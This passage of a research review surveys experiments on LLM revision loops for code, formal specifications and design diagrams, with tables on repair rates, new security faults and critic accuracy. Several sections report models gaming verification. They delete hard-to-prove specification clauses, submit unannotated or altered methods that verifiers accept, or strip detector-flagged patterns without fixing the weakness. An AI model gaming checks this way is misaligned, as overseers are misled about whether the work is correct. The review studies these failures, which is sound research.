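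A checker for meaning would need a statement of what the system should contain. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (2026) tries to supply one by adding domain rules from a knowledge graph to the prompt that asks the model to check a design. Someone has to write those rules for each domain, whereas LADEX's six structural constraints apply to any procedure.

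## Experiments on code and formal specifications

Code can have both omissions and errors, but a program's pass rate doesn't separate them. Low recall corresponds to missing behaviour that the requirements call for, such as handling an invalid input. Low precision corresponds to behaviour that shouldn't be there, such as a wrong result, a security hole, or a new fault in something that used to work. Some studies count how many faulty programs each round repairs and how many good ones it breaks, which at least separates the gains from the damage.

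Formal specifications are closer to designs than code is. A specification states in logic what a program may assume about its inputs (the preconditions) and what it must guarantee about its output (the postconditions). It is sound if it accepts every correct output, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. A false clause makes a specification unsound, and a missing clause makes it incomplete.

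### Repair at equal cost

In 2023, Shinn and colleagues reported that Reflexion, an early revision loop, raised GPT-4's pass rate from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, reports a false-positive rate of 16.3% for the tests that the model wrote for itself on MBPP. The loop stops when a program passes these tests, even if the program is wrong. Self-Refine, which didn't use tests, raised the share of programs that GPT-4 sped up from 27% to 36%, but it made more model calls than its baseline.

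*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared self-repair with writing fresh programs, allowing each method the same total number of programs. In self-repair, a model writes several programs, a test suite checks them, and the model explains each failure and writes a repair. Ten drafts with one repair each make 20 programs, so the paper compared them with 20 fresh drafts. A method succeeded if any of its programs passed the tests.

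The experiments used 2023 versions of Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 300 problems from APPS, a harder benchmark, GPT-4 with ten drafts and one repair each passed 1.05 times as often as with 20 fresh drafts. With two drafts and ten repairs each, it passed 0.97 times as often as with 22 fresh drafts. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on APPS, but only when it started from many drafts. Counting tokens instead of programs produced the same trends.

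After a draft fails, the next model call can be used to repair it or to write a new one. Repair is the better choice only if it is more likely to succeed than a new draft, but models succeeded at repair most often on the easier problems, where a new draft would often have passed too. Starting from more drafts helped, probably because it raised the chance that one of them was nearly right.

The explanations turned out to be the weak point. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's failures, GPT-3.5's repairs beat both its unaided repairs and its fresh drafts at every budget. Olausson and colleagues then asked 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 failing GPT-4 programs, with two explanations per program, and had GPT-4 write 25 repairs from each. These are the shares of repairs that passed:

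| Source of the explanation | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| Programmers | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.7% | 52.6% |

GPT-4's explanations differed from the programmers' mainly in how often the diagnosis was right. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with seven of the programmers' 80. Olausson and colleagues also credit the programmers with suggesting larger changes, but among the explanations that seemed correct, 27% of GPT-4's and 29% of the programmers' did so.

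### Retrying without the failed draft

A repair prompt shows the model its failed program and gives it information about the failure. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the two using a placebo, a notice that said only that the program was wrong. The study gave three small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder from 2024 up to eight retries each on 378 MBPP problems with extra tests.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
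|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and placebo | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test output and written diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher after repair with test output than on its first attempt, but 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts. The test output made no significant difference compared with the placebo for any of the three models.

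Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. The loss shrank as first attempts improved. Across six configurations from two model families, it ranged from 13.8 points for the weakest model to 1.9 for the strongest. If that trend continues, anchoring should have little effect on current models, though this wouldn't make repair better than a fresh attempt. Anchoring may also matter less for diagrams, because a diagram that keeps most of its draft also keeps the correct elements, whereas one fatal error is enough to make a program fail.

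Results for larger models look better, but the comparison is weaker. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to four repairs per problem. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. Most of the gain came from the first two repairs. The models fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and gave a wrong answer.

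The tests that scored these programs also supplied the feedback, and an error message from a failed test can reveal the expected result. The loop stopped as soon as a program passed, so later rounds could not break it. Some of the gain was also unrelated to programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most on HumanEval, partly because its first answers mixed reasoning with code in a way that sometimes kept the software from extracting the program.

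Arimbur concludes that repair becomes a better use of tokens than resampling as models get stronger. *Beyond Passing Tests* criticises a 2026 comparison with a similar result because its repairs always used the model's most likely next token, while its fresh attempts used random sampling. The review also cites evidence for repair from Self-Debug, an earlier method that matched baselines that generated more than ten times as many candidate programs. It found no study that compared explicit loops with the internal revision of reasoning models using the same number of tokens.

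### Richer debugging information

Verma's small models barely benefited from test output, but a failed test often gives little information about the cause. Yin, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow*, tested whether better information would help with complex digital circuits. They used seven designs, including a processor and a neural-network accelerator, with 29 component modules in total.

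A plain loop gave the model its faulty circuit description and the outputs that didn't match. In the richer loop, one model chose internal signals to watch, and a script recorded how they changed as the circuit ran. A second model diagnosed the fault from this recording, and a third rewrote the circuit. The loop also kept a history of earlier errors and fixes so that the models wouldn't repeat them.

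With GPT-5 (2025) and up to ten rounds per module, the richer loop produced working versions of all seven designs and all 29 modules, while the plain loop produced working versions of four designs and 26 modules. A circuit counted as working if it passed handwritten tests withheld from both loops, so the richer loop's advantage can't come merely from satisfying its own tests.

The ablation changed several things together, so it isn't clear whether the signals, the history or the separate diagnosis helped most. It also matched the number of rounds but not the number of model calls, which is higher per round in the richer loop. The failures were in the three designs with either the most intricate logic or many connected parts, which fits the idea that faults deep inside a circuit are hard to find from mismatched outputs alone.

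In a second experiment, with GPT-5.4 (2026), Yin and colleagues did control the budget, allowing direct prompting at least 25 calls and $1.30 per design, slightly more than their full system ever used. Repeated fresh attempts solved one of the seven designs, one draft with repeated repairs solved two, and the full system solved all seven. But much of that advantage came before any debugging, since the system solved only two designs without its written plan of what each module should do. The system also builds its tests from this plan, so removing it weakened the feedback as well.

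Context made a similar difference when *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (2024) add missing error-handling code to existing programs. With up to four rounds of compiler and test feedback, the model solved 84.5% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts. Adding relevant context from a tool called EXCODER to the same feedback raised this to 96.2%. Most successful repairs came in the first round, so further rounds wouldn't have closed the gap.

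### Repairs and new faults

Few studies of code report separately what each round of revision fixed and what it broke. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) reports both for security. Five open models from 2023 and 2024, including Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and Code Llama 34B, each wrote 1,404 programs in eight languages. A detector searched the code for known insecure patterns and identified any it found. The models then revised all their programs three times, including those in which the detector had found nothing.

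| | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of programs rated secure | 70.7% | 76.7% | 78.4% | 79.4% |

In the first round, Qwen2.5-Coder repaired nearly 8% of its programs and introduced a weakness into fewer than 1%. By the third round, new weaknesses affected about 1% to 2% of programs, while the average net gain fell to one percentage point. If that range holds for the average model, the new faults offset between half and two thirds of the repairs in that round.

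Datta and colleagues recommend running one round by default, running more only on programs that remain insecure, and stopping when the number of new faults approaches the number of repairs. Limiting further rounds to insecure programs is especially sensible because if the detector finds nothing wrong with a program, another revision can't improve its score but can lower it.

The same detector gave the feedback and judged these repairs, so a model could improve its score by removing a suspicious pattern without fixing the underlying weakness. The study reports no tests of whether the programs still worked. It also counted anything other than complete code as insecure. The revision prompt asked for code alone, but the published example of a first prompt did not, so some apparent security repairs may only have been changes in format.

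*Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) counted more cases of damage. It followed models as they repaired infrastructure code, the files that configure cloud servers and their access permissions. In 2,639 cases, a security check that had previously passed failed after a repair. Later rounds reversed 967 of these failures, usually in the next round, and left 1,672 in place. The first three rounds caused 769, 711 and 616 new failures, but the number fell partly because fewer files were still being repaired.

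Permission settings were particularly unstable. The models alternated between versions that satisfied different checks, so the final result could depend on when the loop stopped. A loop that saved its best version would avoid some of this loss.

### Ten rounds of improvement

Damage from revision is easiest to see when the starting code has no flaws. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten C and Java programs that had passed several analysis tools and an expert review. GPT-4o (2024) revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of prompt, without feedback from tests or analysis tools.

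| Request | New vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| Make the code better | 67 | 14 |
| Make the code more secure | 38 | 7 |

The average program had about two vulnerabilities in the first rounds and about six in rounds eight to ten. Prompts to improve security reduced the number of vulnerabilities in 27% of rounds, mostly early ones, but vulnerabilities added later outweighed those reductions. When GPT-4o tried to make code more secure, it sometimes added unnecessary layers of encryption or replaced standard library functions with faulty versions of its own.

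The experiment can't measure the net value of revision, because the original programs had no known vulnerabilities to repair. Similarly, a diagram with no wrong elements can't be used to measure the benefit of a critic's deletions. The total for new features also partly reflects longer and more complex programs, which have more places for faults. More complex revisions tended to have more vulnerabilities, with a correlation of 0.64.

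The starting programs in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) could have faults, so revisions could help as well as harm. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of 96 series of revisions had more vulnerabilities than at the start. Newer models did better on a narrower measure that counts only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. These increased in 10.5% of series for GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The average change per program was close to zero for all three (+0.13, −0.01 and −0.13), so new vulnerabilities and repairs roughly cancelled out.

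The same study used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for reliability problems, such as unfinished functions, and reports that these increased in 42.5% to 52.5% of series. Those figures need caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall rate of 52.5% is lower than its rates for both Java (62.5%) and Python (58.1%), the only two languages tested.

Some of the worst changes were deletions. When asked to simplify a program, the model removed a function that validated user input. A security scanner missed the deletion because the remaining code matched none of its patterns, just as the requirements deleted from Aryashad and Jin's diagrams left nothing for a checker to find.

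Chen and colleagues tried rejecting every revision that introduced a new scanner warning. With GPT-5 Nano, this eliminated increases in serious vulnerabilities that the scanner could detect, but Claude Opus 4.5 found more hidden security problems in 20.8% of the final programs, compared with 12.5% without the scanner. They suggest that models attempt larger changes once their code passes a scan. That seems unlikely, because the total number of lines changed was almost the same (71,348 with the scanner and 71,998 without). The difference in hidden problems also amounts to at most eight of 96 series and could be due to chance.

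A Self-Refine loop on the same programs did about as well as no protection, at 10.4%. The best result, 2.1%, came from a system that marks functions important to security and rejects any revision that removes them. But it completed only 77% of the requested changes, so preserving correct code meant giving up some improvements.

Revisions that add code can also cause damage that tests miss. In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), the correct repair to a Java program was to add one check, before a particular read, that enough data remained. The model added six such checks. Three were unnecessary, and another made the program mistake part of a message for something else when data ran short. All the tests passed because none covered that situation.

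### Soundness, completeness and a sorting function

A verifier can avoid some of these gaps in testing because it tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. But the proof is only as useful as the specification, which can be sound without being complete.

A natural postcondition for a function that sorts a list of numbers is that the output is ordered. Any correct sorting program satisfies it, so a verifier can accept the specification. But a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies it, since an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

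For the input 2, 1, 2, the correct output is 1, 2, 2. Five possible wrong outputs are the empty list; the shorter list 1, 2; the unchanged input; the list 1, 1, 2; and the list 1, 2, 3. Different postconditions reject different numbers of these:

| Postcondition | Accepts the correct output | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Yes | 1 of 5 |
| Ordered, with the same length as the input | Yes | 3 of 5 |
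| Ordered, with the same length, and containing only values from the input | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| Ordered, with each value appearing as often as in the input | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Each value larger than the one before | No | 2 of 5 |

Adding a clause to a postcondition can only narrow the set of outputs it accepts, so completeness can't fall and soundness can't rise. Deleting a clause has the opposite effect. These measures differ slightly from precision and recall, because a redundant clause lowers neither of them as long as it's true.

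Suppose a model writes the fourth postcondition for a correct sorting program, but the verifier can't prove the clause about how often each value appears. Such proofs often need extra annotations in the code. The model could add them, but deleting the clause is easier. If it does, the verifier accepts the remaining clause, "ordered", and the loop stops. The specification is still sound, but it now rejects only one of the five wrong outputs instead of all five.

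The verifier can't prevent this because it only checks the specification against the given program. It can report that a clause is too strong for that program or that it can't find a proof, but it can't detect a missing clause. Strengthening a precondition is another easy way to pass verification. For example, if the specification of a sorting function covers only empty lists, almost any postcondition becomes easy to prove.

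A problem similar to the one in the sorting example occurred in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) examined a function that finds the values two lists share. The function's specification required every value in the output to appear in both lists, but didn't require every shared value to appear in the output. Human reviewers had rated the specification as strong, but it accepted outputs that were missing one of the shared values and received a completeness score of 0.6.

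Soundness is also easier to turn into feedback. A single correct output that the specification rejects shows that a clause is wrong, and *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) gives the model such counterexamples. To find a missing clause, its system has to search an unlimited number of possible outputs for a wrong one that the specification accepts. It makes this search manageable by assuming that each input has exactly one correct output, which is true of sorting but not of a function that may return any shortest route between two towns.

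### Specifications that verify but say little

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of measurements in *Spec-Harness*. They used three existing systems that draft specifications for Java methods and revise them with feedback from a verifier. They ran these systems with six models, from Code Llama 34B (2023) to Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). Together with two older tools that don't use language models, the systems produced 14,934 specifications that the verifier accepted and the researchers could score.

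Misu and colleagues scored soundness by checking whether each postcondition accepted the correct outputs for five inputs. They scored completeness by changing those outputs slightly, for instance by adding one to a number, and checking whether the postcondition rejected the changed outputs. A specification counted as mostly sound or mostly complete if it passed at least three quarters of the relevant checks.

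| Accepted specifications | Mostly sound | Mostly complete | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2% | 40.1% | 35.6% |
| With a postcondition and unchanged code | about 88% | about 54% | about 48% |

The second row follows from the scoring rules, which gave zero on every measure to the 25.7% of accepted outputs that either had no postcondition or came with a changed program. Without these outputs, it is clearer that the specifications were usually true but often too weak. Their soundness may be higher than measured, since the scoring handles arithmetic and changes to arrays imperfectly.

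The outputs that scored zero show that a verifier can accept an answer that doesn't specify the original method. In 1,888 cases, the final answer was the original Java method with no specification, and in another 657, the model had changed the body of the method it was supposed to specify. AutoSpec with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B passed verification on 38.5% of a 662-method benchmark, but all 255 accepted outputs were unannotated methods.

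Houdini, one of the older tools, starts with a large set of possible clauses and repeatedly removes those that the verifier refutes, without adding any. The verifier accepted its results for 94% of the methods in the smaller benchmark, more than for any language model, but only 2% of the methods received a specification that was mostly sound and mostly complete. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones remained. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the preconditions ruled out every valid input.

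These results show that verifier-driven loops can end with weak specifications, but not how often revision weakened them. Misu and colleagues scored only the final versions, and some may have been weak from the first draft. About a third of the accepted outputs from SpecGen and AutoSpec had no postcondition, compared with 2.6% of those from FormalBench's prompts, so a better prompt can prevent such specifications even when the verifier would accept them.

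A loop can also rely on a person to write the important clauses. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes the original AutoSpec for C programs, which verified 79% of 251 programs within five attempts but depended on users to supply correct and complete properties. If these properties are too weak, the proof has limited value however well the model fills in the rest.

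### Feedback about missing clauses

A loop can get feedback on completeness by testing the specification against faulty programs. Researchers create mutants by making small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and check how many the specification rejects. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) counts a set of postconditions as complete only if it accepts the original program and rejects every mutant. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025), which introduced FormalBench, scores completeness as the share of mutants that fail verification. Its human annotators judged eight of 20 generated specifications complete.

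Such scores can give a revision loop misleading feedback. A verifier may reject a mutant because it ran out of time, not because the specification caught the fault. When Misu and colleagues examined FormalBench's score on 55 specifications, only 27% of the apparent detections came from a postcondition that ruled out the mutant's behaviour. A single score also doesn't identify which clause to change.

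They therefore gave coding agents separate scores for the soundness and completeness of preconditions and postconditions. Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Codex and VeriAct, an agent built for the study, ran with GPT-6.1 Sol, all 2026 models. Each agent had ten tool calls per task, both with the new scores and without them, and had to submit one final specification. The final evaluation used inputs that the agents had never seen. Each cell gives the percentage of 120 tasks without the scores and then with them:

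| Agent and benchmark | Verified | Mostly sound | Mostly complete | Sound and complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 86 → 74 | 81 → 72 | 54 → 62 | 52 → 62 |
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 88 → 88 | 74 → 82 | 65 → 76 | 60 → 75 |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 90 → 88 | 79 → 69 | 62 → 64 | 57 → 63 |
| Claude Code, FormalBench | 68 → 45 | 62 → 38 | 26 → 33 | 23 → 28 |
| Codex, FormalBench | 74 → 69 | 47 → 55 | 33 → 43 | 25 → 41 |
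| VeriAct, FormalBench | 87 → 68 | 67 → 41 | 33 → 38 | 25 → 28 |

Completeness rose in all six comparisons. The share of specifications that were both mostly sound and mostly complete also rose in all six, and the increase was significant in both Codex comparisons and in Claude Code's comparison on SpecGenBench. Most of the other gains were within the roughly six points that Misu and colleagues consider too small for their measurements to resolve.

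Only Codex improved on soundness as well. Claude Code's soundness fell for a fairly harmless reason, which is that an unverified specification counted as a failure on every measure. In 37 tasks, it submitted a specification that had reached the target scores but hadn't passed the verifier. Stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and each call to the scoring tool used up a call that could have gone to the proof. A larger budget might have let Claude Code finish some of these proofs, but tasks with the new scores already took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long.

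## Experiments on whether models find faults in drafts

When no compiler, rule checker or verifier covers a fault, the model has to find it. Once it has found an omission, it still has to write the missing element correctly, whereas it only has to delete a surplus element. Precision therefore depends more on finding faults than recall does. Scores from before and after a revision don't show whether the model missed the faults or found them and repaired them badly, so the experiments in this section are useful mainly to the extent that they separate these two failures.

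### Self-correction without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reports the best-known negative result. The researchers had models answer questions, review their answers and answer again. They then repeated the test, using an answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right. The table gives the percentage of right answers on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

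| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without the answer key, every score fell. GPT-3.5's score on common sense probably fell so far largely because its prompt told it to find problems with its answer, which implied that there were some. The wording also mattered for Llama 2 70B. Its mathematics score fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer. No wording that the researchers tried improved a score.

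The gains with the answer key aren't good evidence that models can fix errors either. Each common-sense question has five options, so a model that knew its answer was wrong and guessed twice among the other four would correct half of its errors. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

A smaller test in the same paper is much closer to design work. It reuses the Self-Refine task of fitting up to 30 given concepts into a text, and the score measures recall. In the original experiment, the prompt for the first draft did not clearly require every concept, but the feedback prompt directed the model to look for missing ones. With those prompts, the loop raised GPT-3.5's coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the researchers rewrote the first prompt to require all the concepts, the first draft alone reached 81.8%, and the loop then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

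A design study has the same weakness if only the critic's prompt includes the rule that every requirement must appear in the diagram. Khamsepour and colleagues avoided this by putting all their constraints in the prompt for the first draft.

The rest of the paper's evidence applies less well to designs. A mathematics answer is right or wrong as a whole, so a single bad change ruins it. But a diagram can improve even when the critic finds only two of ten faults, as long as the critic does little damage elsewhere.

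### Locating an error and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can fix them. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning from PaLM 2, split each into steps, and marked the first mistake. The tasks were simple, such as sorting words, tracking objects as they change hands, and doing arithmetic. People marked four of the tasks by hand and agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

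Five models from 2023 often failed to find faults. The best of them, GPT-4, correctly identified the first faulty step or reported that there was none in 53% of cases. PaLM 2 did so in about 25%.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a fault, the researchers discarded the faulty step and had the model write it again, up to eight times, until it differed from the original. PaLM 2 received no criticism of the step and continued from the new version. For comparison, the researchers did the same from a randomly chosen step.

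| Task | Wrong answers put right, true location | Wrong answers put right, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Tracking objects | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% |
| Closing brackets | 18% | 5% | 7% |

Knowing the error's location clearly helped, but the title's phrase "can correct them" overstates the result. Most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location, and a random location gave about 30% to 60% of the same gain. Losses also matter more when more of the first answers are correct. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on the object-tracking task, a model starting at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

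They also found that models raised more false alarms on faultless chains when they judged each step separately than when they judged the whole chain at once, probably because every extra judgement is another chance to object. The same applies to a critic that checks a diagram one element at a time. If it wrongly objects to 5% of correct elements, it will find fault with at least one of the 30 correct elements in the earlier 40-element draft about 79% of the time.

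These tasks are artificial, and unlike in a diagram, an early mistake in a chain of reasoning usually makes everything after it wrong. Still, models of the generation tested here miss plain errors in sorting and arithmetic, so they are unlikely to judge reliably whether a class belongs in a design.

### People and models on a second pass

Tao and colleagues, whose multiple-choice mathematics test showed that revising was hard to tell apart from answering from scratch, gave the same task to crowdworkers with no special expertise. The researchers also added two tasks: guessing a film reviewer's rating out of ten from the text of the review, and answering questions about the order of events.

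On the mathematics questions, the average person improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on a second pass, while the scores of the five models, all from 2024 and early 2025, changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. When guessing ratings, people reduced their squared error by 18%, while every model's error rose, by 5% to 29%. On ordering events, people gained about two points and the models' results were mixed. According to the paper's text, no model gained significantly over a fresh attempt, but its table shows that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on ordering events (53.0% to 54.8%). Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, were tested only on mathematics, and both scores fell slightly.

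The prompt, which required the models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, caused part of their trouble. With a different prompt, which allowed them to revise a rating only if they could identify a specific error, they made far fewer changes and did less harm, though they still did some.

#### Noticing without fixing

The more useful part of the study directly measures whether models notice their errors. A model that does should change wrong answers more often than right ones. On the mathematics questions, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to tell which answers were doubtful. On the film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6, so they had almost no ability to do this.

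Even a model that is good at noticing its errors may not gain accuracy by revising. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and the model changes 5% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it is six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. It then changes 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones. If a third of those 60 changes land on the right option, the model gains 20 right answers and loses 40, which leaves 780.

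Tao and colleagues then removed the need for models to detect their own errors by telling each model whether its answer was right, without revealing the correct option. Guessing among the other three options would correct 33% of errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%. GPT-4o was at chance, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17%. The models kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right, which accounts for much of the weaker models' improvement.

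This result disagrees with Tyen and colleagues, who concluded that the bottleneck was noticing errors. Here, several models were told that an answer was wrong and still couldn't improve it. However, Tyen and colleagues told models where the error was, which is much more useful than telling them only that the answer is wrong.

Weakness at fixing faults hardly matters when the fault is a surplus element, because deleting the element is a complete repair. If the critic in the example above reviewed the 40-element draft and deleted whatever it doubted, it would remove 30% of the wrong elements and 5% of the right ones. Precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.80, and F1 would stay the same because the ratio of those two rates, six, is exactly the break-even ratio for that draft. On this reasoning, self-critique should help precision rather than recall.

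However, the ratio of six comes from questions with a definite answer. On the film ratings, the models' ability to notice their errors almost disappeared. Whether a diagram needs a Manager class is partly a matter of judgement, as the disagreements among expert modellers show. The models' ability to notice surplus elements probably falls somewhere between these two results, but neither task tests it.

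### Repeating the original failure

Multiple choice also makes revision easier than it is in design, because the right answer is among the options. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a more open task. Eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, had to supply four trick questions at a time, of the kind psychologists use to test whether people think past an obvious wrong answer. In one version the models invented new questions, and in the other they looked for existing ones that weren't already in the published tests.

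Three model judges checked every question against written rules, and one objection was enough to reject it. The model that wrote the questions then had to explain why its rejected ones had failed, write advice for itself, and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Of the 567 second attempts that also failed, 484 (85%) failed in the same way as the first.

The 85% is less damning than it looks because it leaves out the second attempts that succeeded. The published figures imply about 790 second attempts in all, of which roughly 61% repeated the original kind of failure. A few kinds of failure were also so common that chance alone would have produced a repeat rate of 75%.

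Weatherhead and colleagues argue that the gains came mostly from having another try. A plain retry, with no advice, did about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. The third, a written explanation of the failure, did somewhat better, but within individual models this advantage was not significant for six of the eight. Their own pass rates allow a further check, which supports them only in part:

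| | First attempts that passed | Second attempts that passed (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing new questions | 17% | 13% |
| Finding existing questions | 29% | 44% |

Second attempts were no better than first attempts for invented questions but considerably better for existing ones, so the models may have learned something from the rejection, even if only which questions to avoid.

The task resembles design in that a model must produce several items that satisfy written rules, without a list of options to choose from. But the questions don't depend on one another as the elements of a design do. The judges, not the models, identified the failures, so the experiment tests whether models can fix faults, not whether they notice them. Questions that had passed were left unchanged, so the score could not fall, as it could in a loop that rewrites a whole diagram.

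### Finding faults in sequence diagrams

Ahmed and colleagues tested MCeT, the tool for checking sequence diagrams, on 76 designs that GPT-3.5 had drawn from industrial requirements. Researchers had deliberately made some of the requirements vague, inconsistent or incomplete. Experienced engineers had already listed 135 faults in the diagrams. GPT-4o-mini was the critic, and two of the paper's authors judged whether the faults it reported were real.

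| Check | Reports | Real | Share real | Engineers' faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole diagram at once | 134 | 78 | 58% | 34% |
| Each element of the diagram | 505 | 254 | 50% | 32% |
| Each requirement | 885 | 764 | 86% | 59% |
| All three together | 1,524 | 1,096 | 72% | 68% |
| All three, after filtering | 1,155 | 938 | 81% | 65% |

The first row is closest to an ordinary revision loop, in which the model reads the requirements and the draft once and lists what is wrong. That critic missed two thirds of the faults the engineers had found, and four in ten of the faults it reported were false. A reviser that acted on every reported fault would often change things that were already right.

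Splitting the work into small checks found about twice as many of the faults the engineers had listed. It also found hundreds of real problems that weren't on their list, although several reports can describe the same fault.

The filter in the last row discards a complaint if it conflicts with a requirement that the critic has already judged to be satisfied. Among complaints from the check of elements, it removed 181 of 251 false ones but also 123 of 254 real ones. Discarding those real complaints is a considerable loss for precision in the final design, because asking what each message is for is the most likely way to find a surplus one.

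Larger models made fewer false complaints but still missed many faults. On eight of the diagrams, 10 of GPT-4o's 12 complaints from the single reading were real, but it found only four of the engineers' 14 faults, while DeepSeek-R1 found seven. With all the checks combined, before filtering, each model found 12. The sample is small and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the results suggest that the instruction to go through the requirements one by one can matter as much as the choice of model.

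Nobody revised the diagrams, so the study measures only whether the critics found faults. The critics also checked diagrams they hadn't drawn, though GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4o models come from the same company. A model reviewing its own work might do worse.

### Critics of code

The classic study on code is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), which describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The same programmers then compared and rated critiques of the altered code, and training rewarded the critiques they preferred. Because the raters knew about the inserted bugs, they could check whether each critique caught them.

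Both CriticGPT and plain ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, even though the reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each program. But the models also reported many more trivial or imaginary problems. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones.

McAleese and colleagues made the critic quote one passage after another and comment on each. Their method then selected the critique with the highest sum of predicted quality and a bonus for length. A larger bonus gave more thorough critiques but also more false claims, so they could adjust the balance between the two. They didn't know which setting would be best for training models, because they would have had to run the whole training process once for each setting to find out.

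The trade-off is between the critic's own precision and recall, which are separate from the design's. Depending on its content, a false complaint can lead a reviser to add something useless or delete something correct. A critic that finds more real faults but also makes more false complaints therefore doesn't necessarily favour recall in the finished design.

Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and the resulting critiques were about as thorough as the model's alone but contained fewer imaginary problems. In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it objected, a second look led to a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when people simply rated such answers again. The objections were therefore useful, although about three quarters of them did not lead to a substantially lower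 rating.

The trade-off persists in newer models. Dong's 2026 auditor, a GPT-5.6 model not specially trained as a critic, flagged more faulty programs with every extra reading, but also wrongly flagged more correct ones.

### A review tool in daily use

Companies now use such critics routinely, but often evaluate them by time. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that comments on proposed code changes at TATA 1mg, an Indian healthcare company. A month-long trial in 2024 assigned changes to one group with the tool and two without it. The analysis covered 721 changes, after excluding very large and very small ones.

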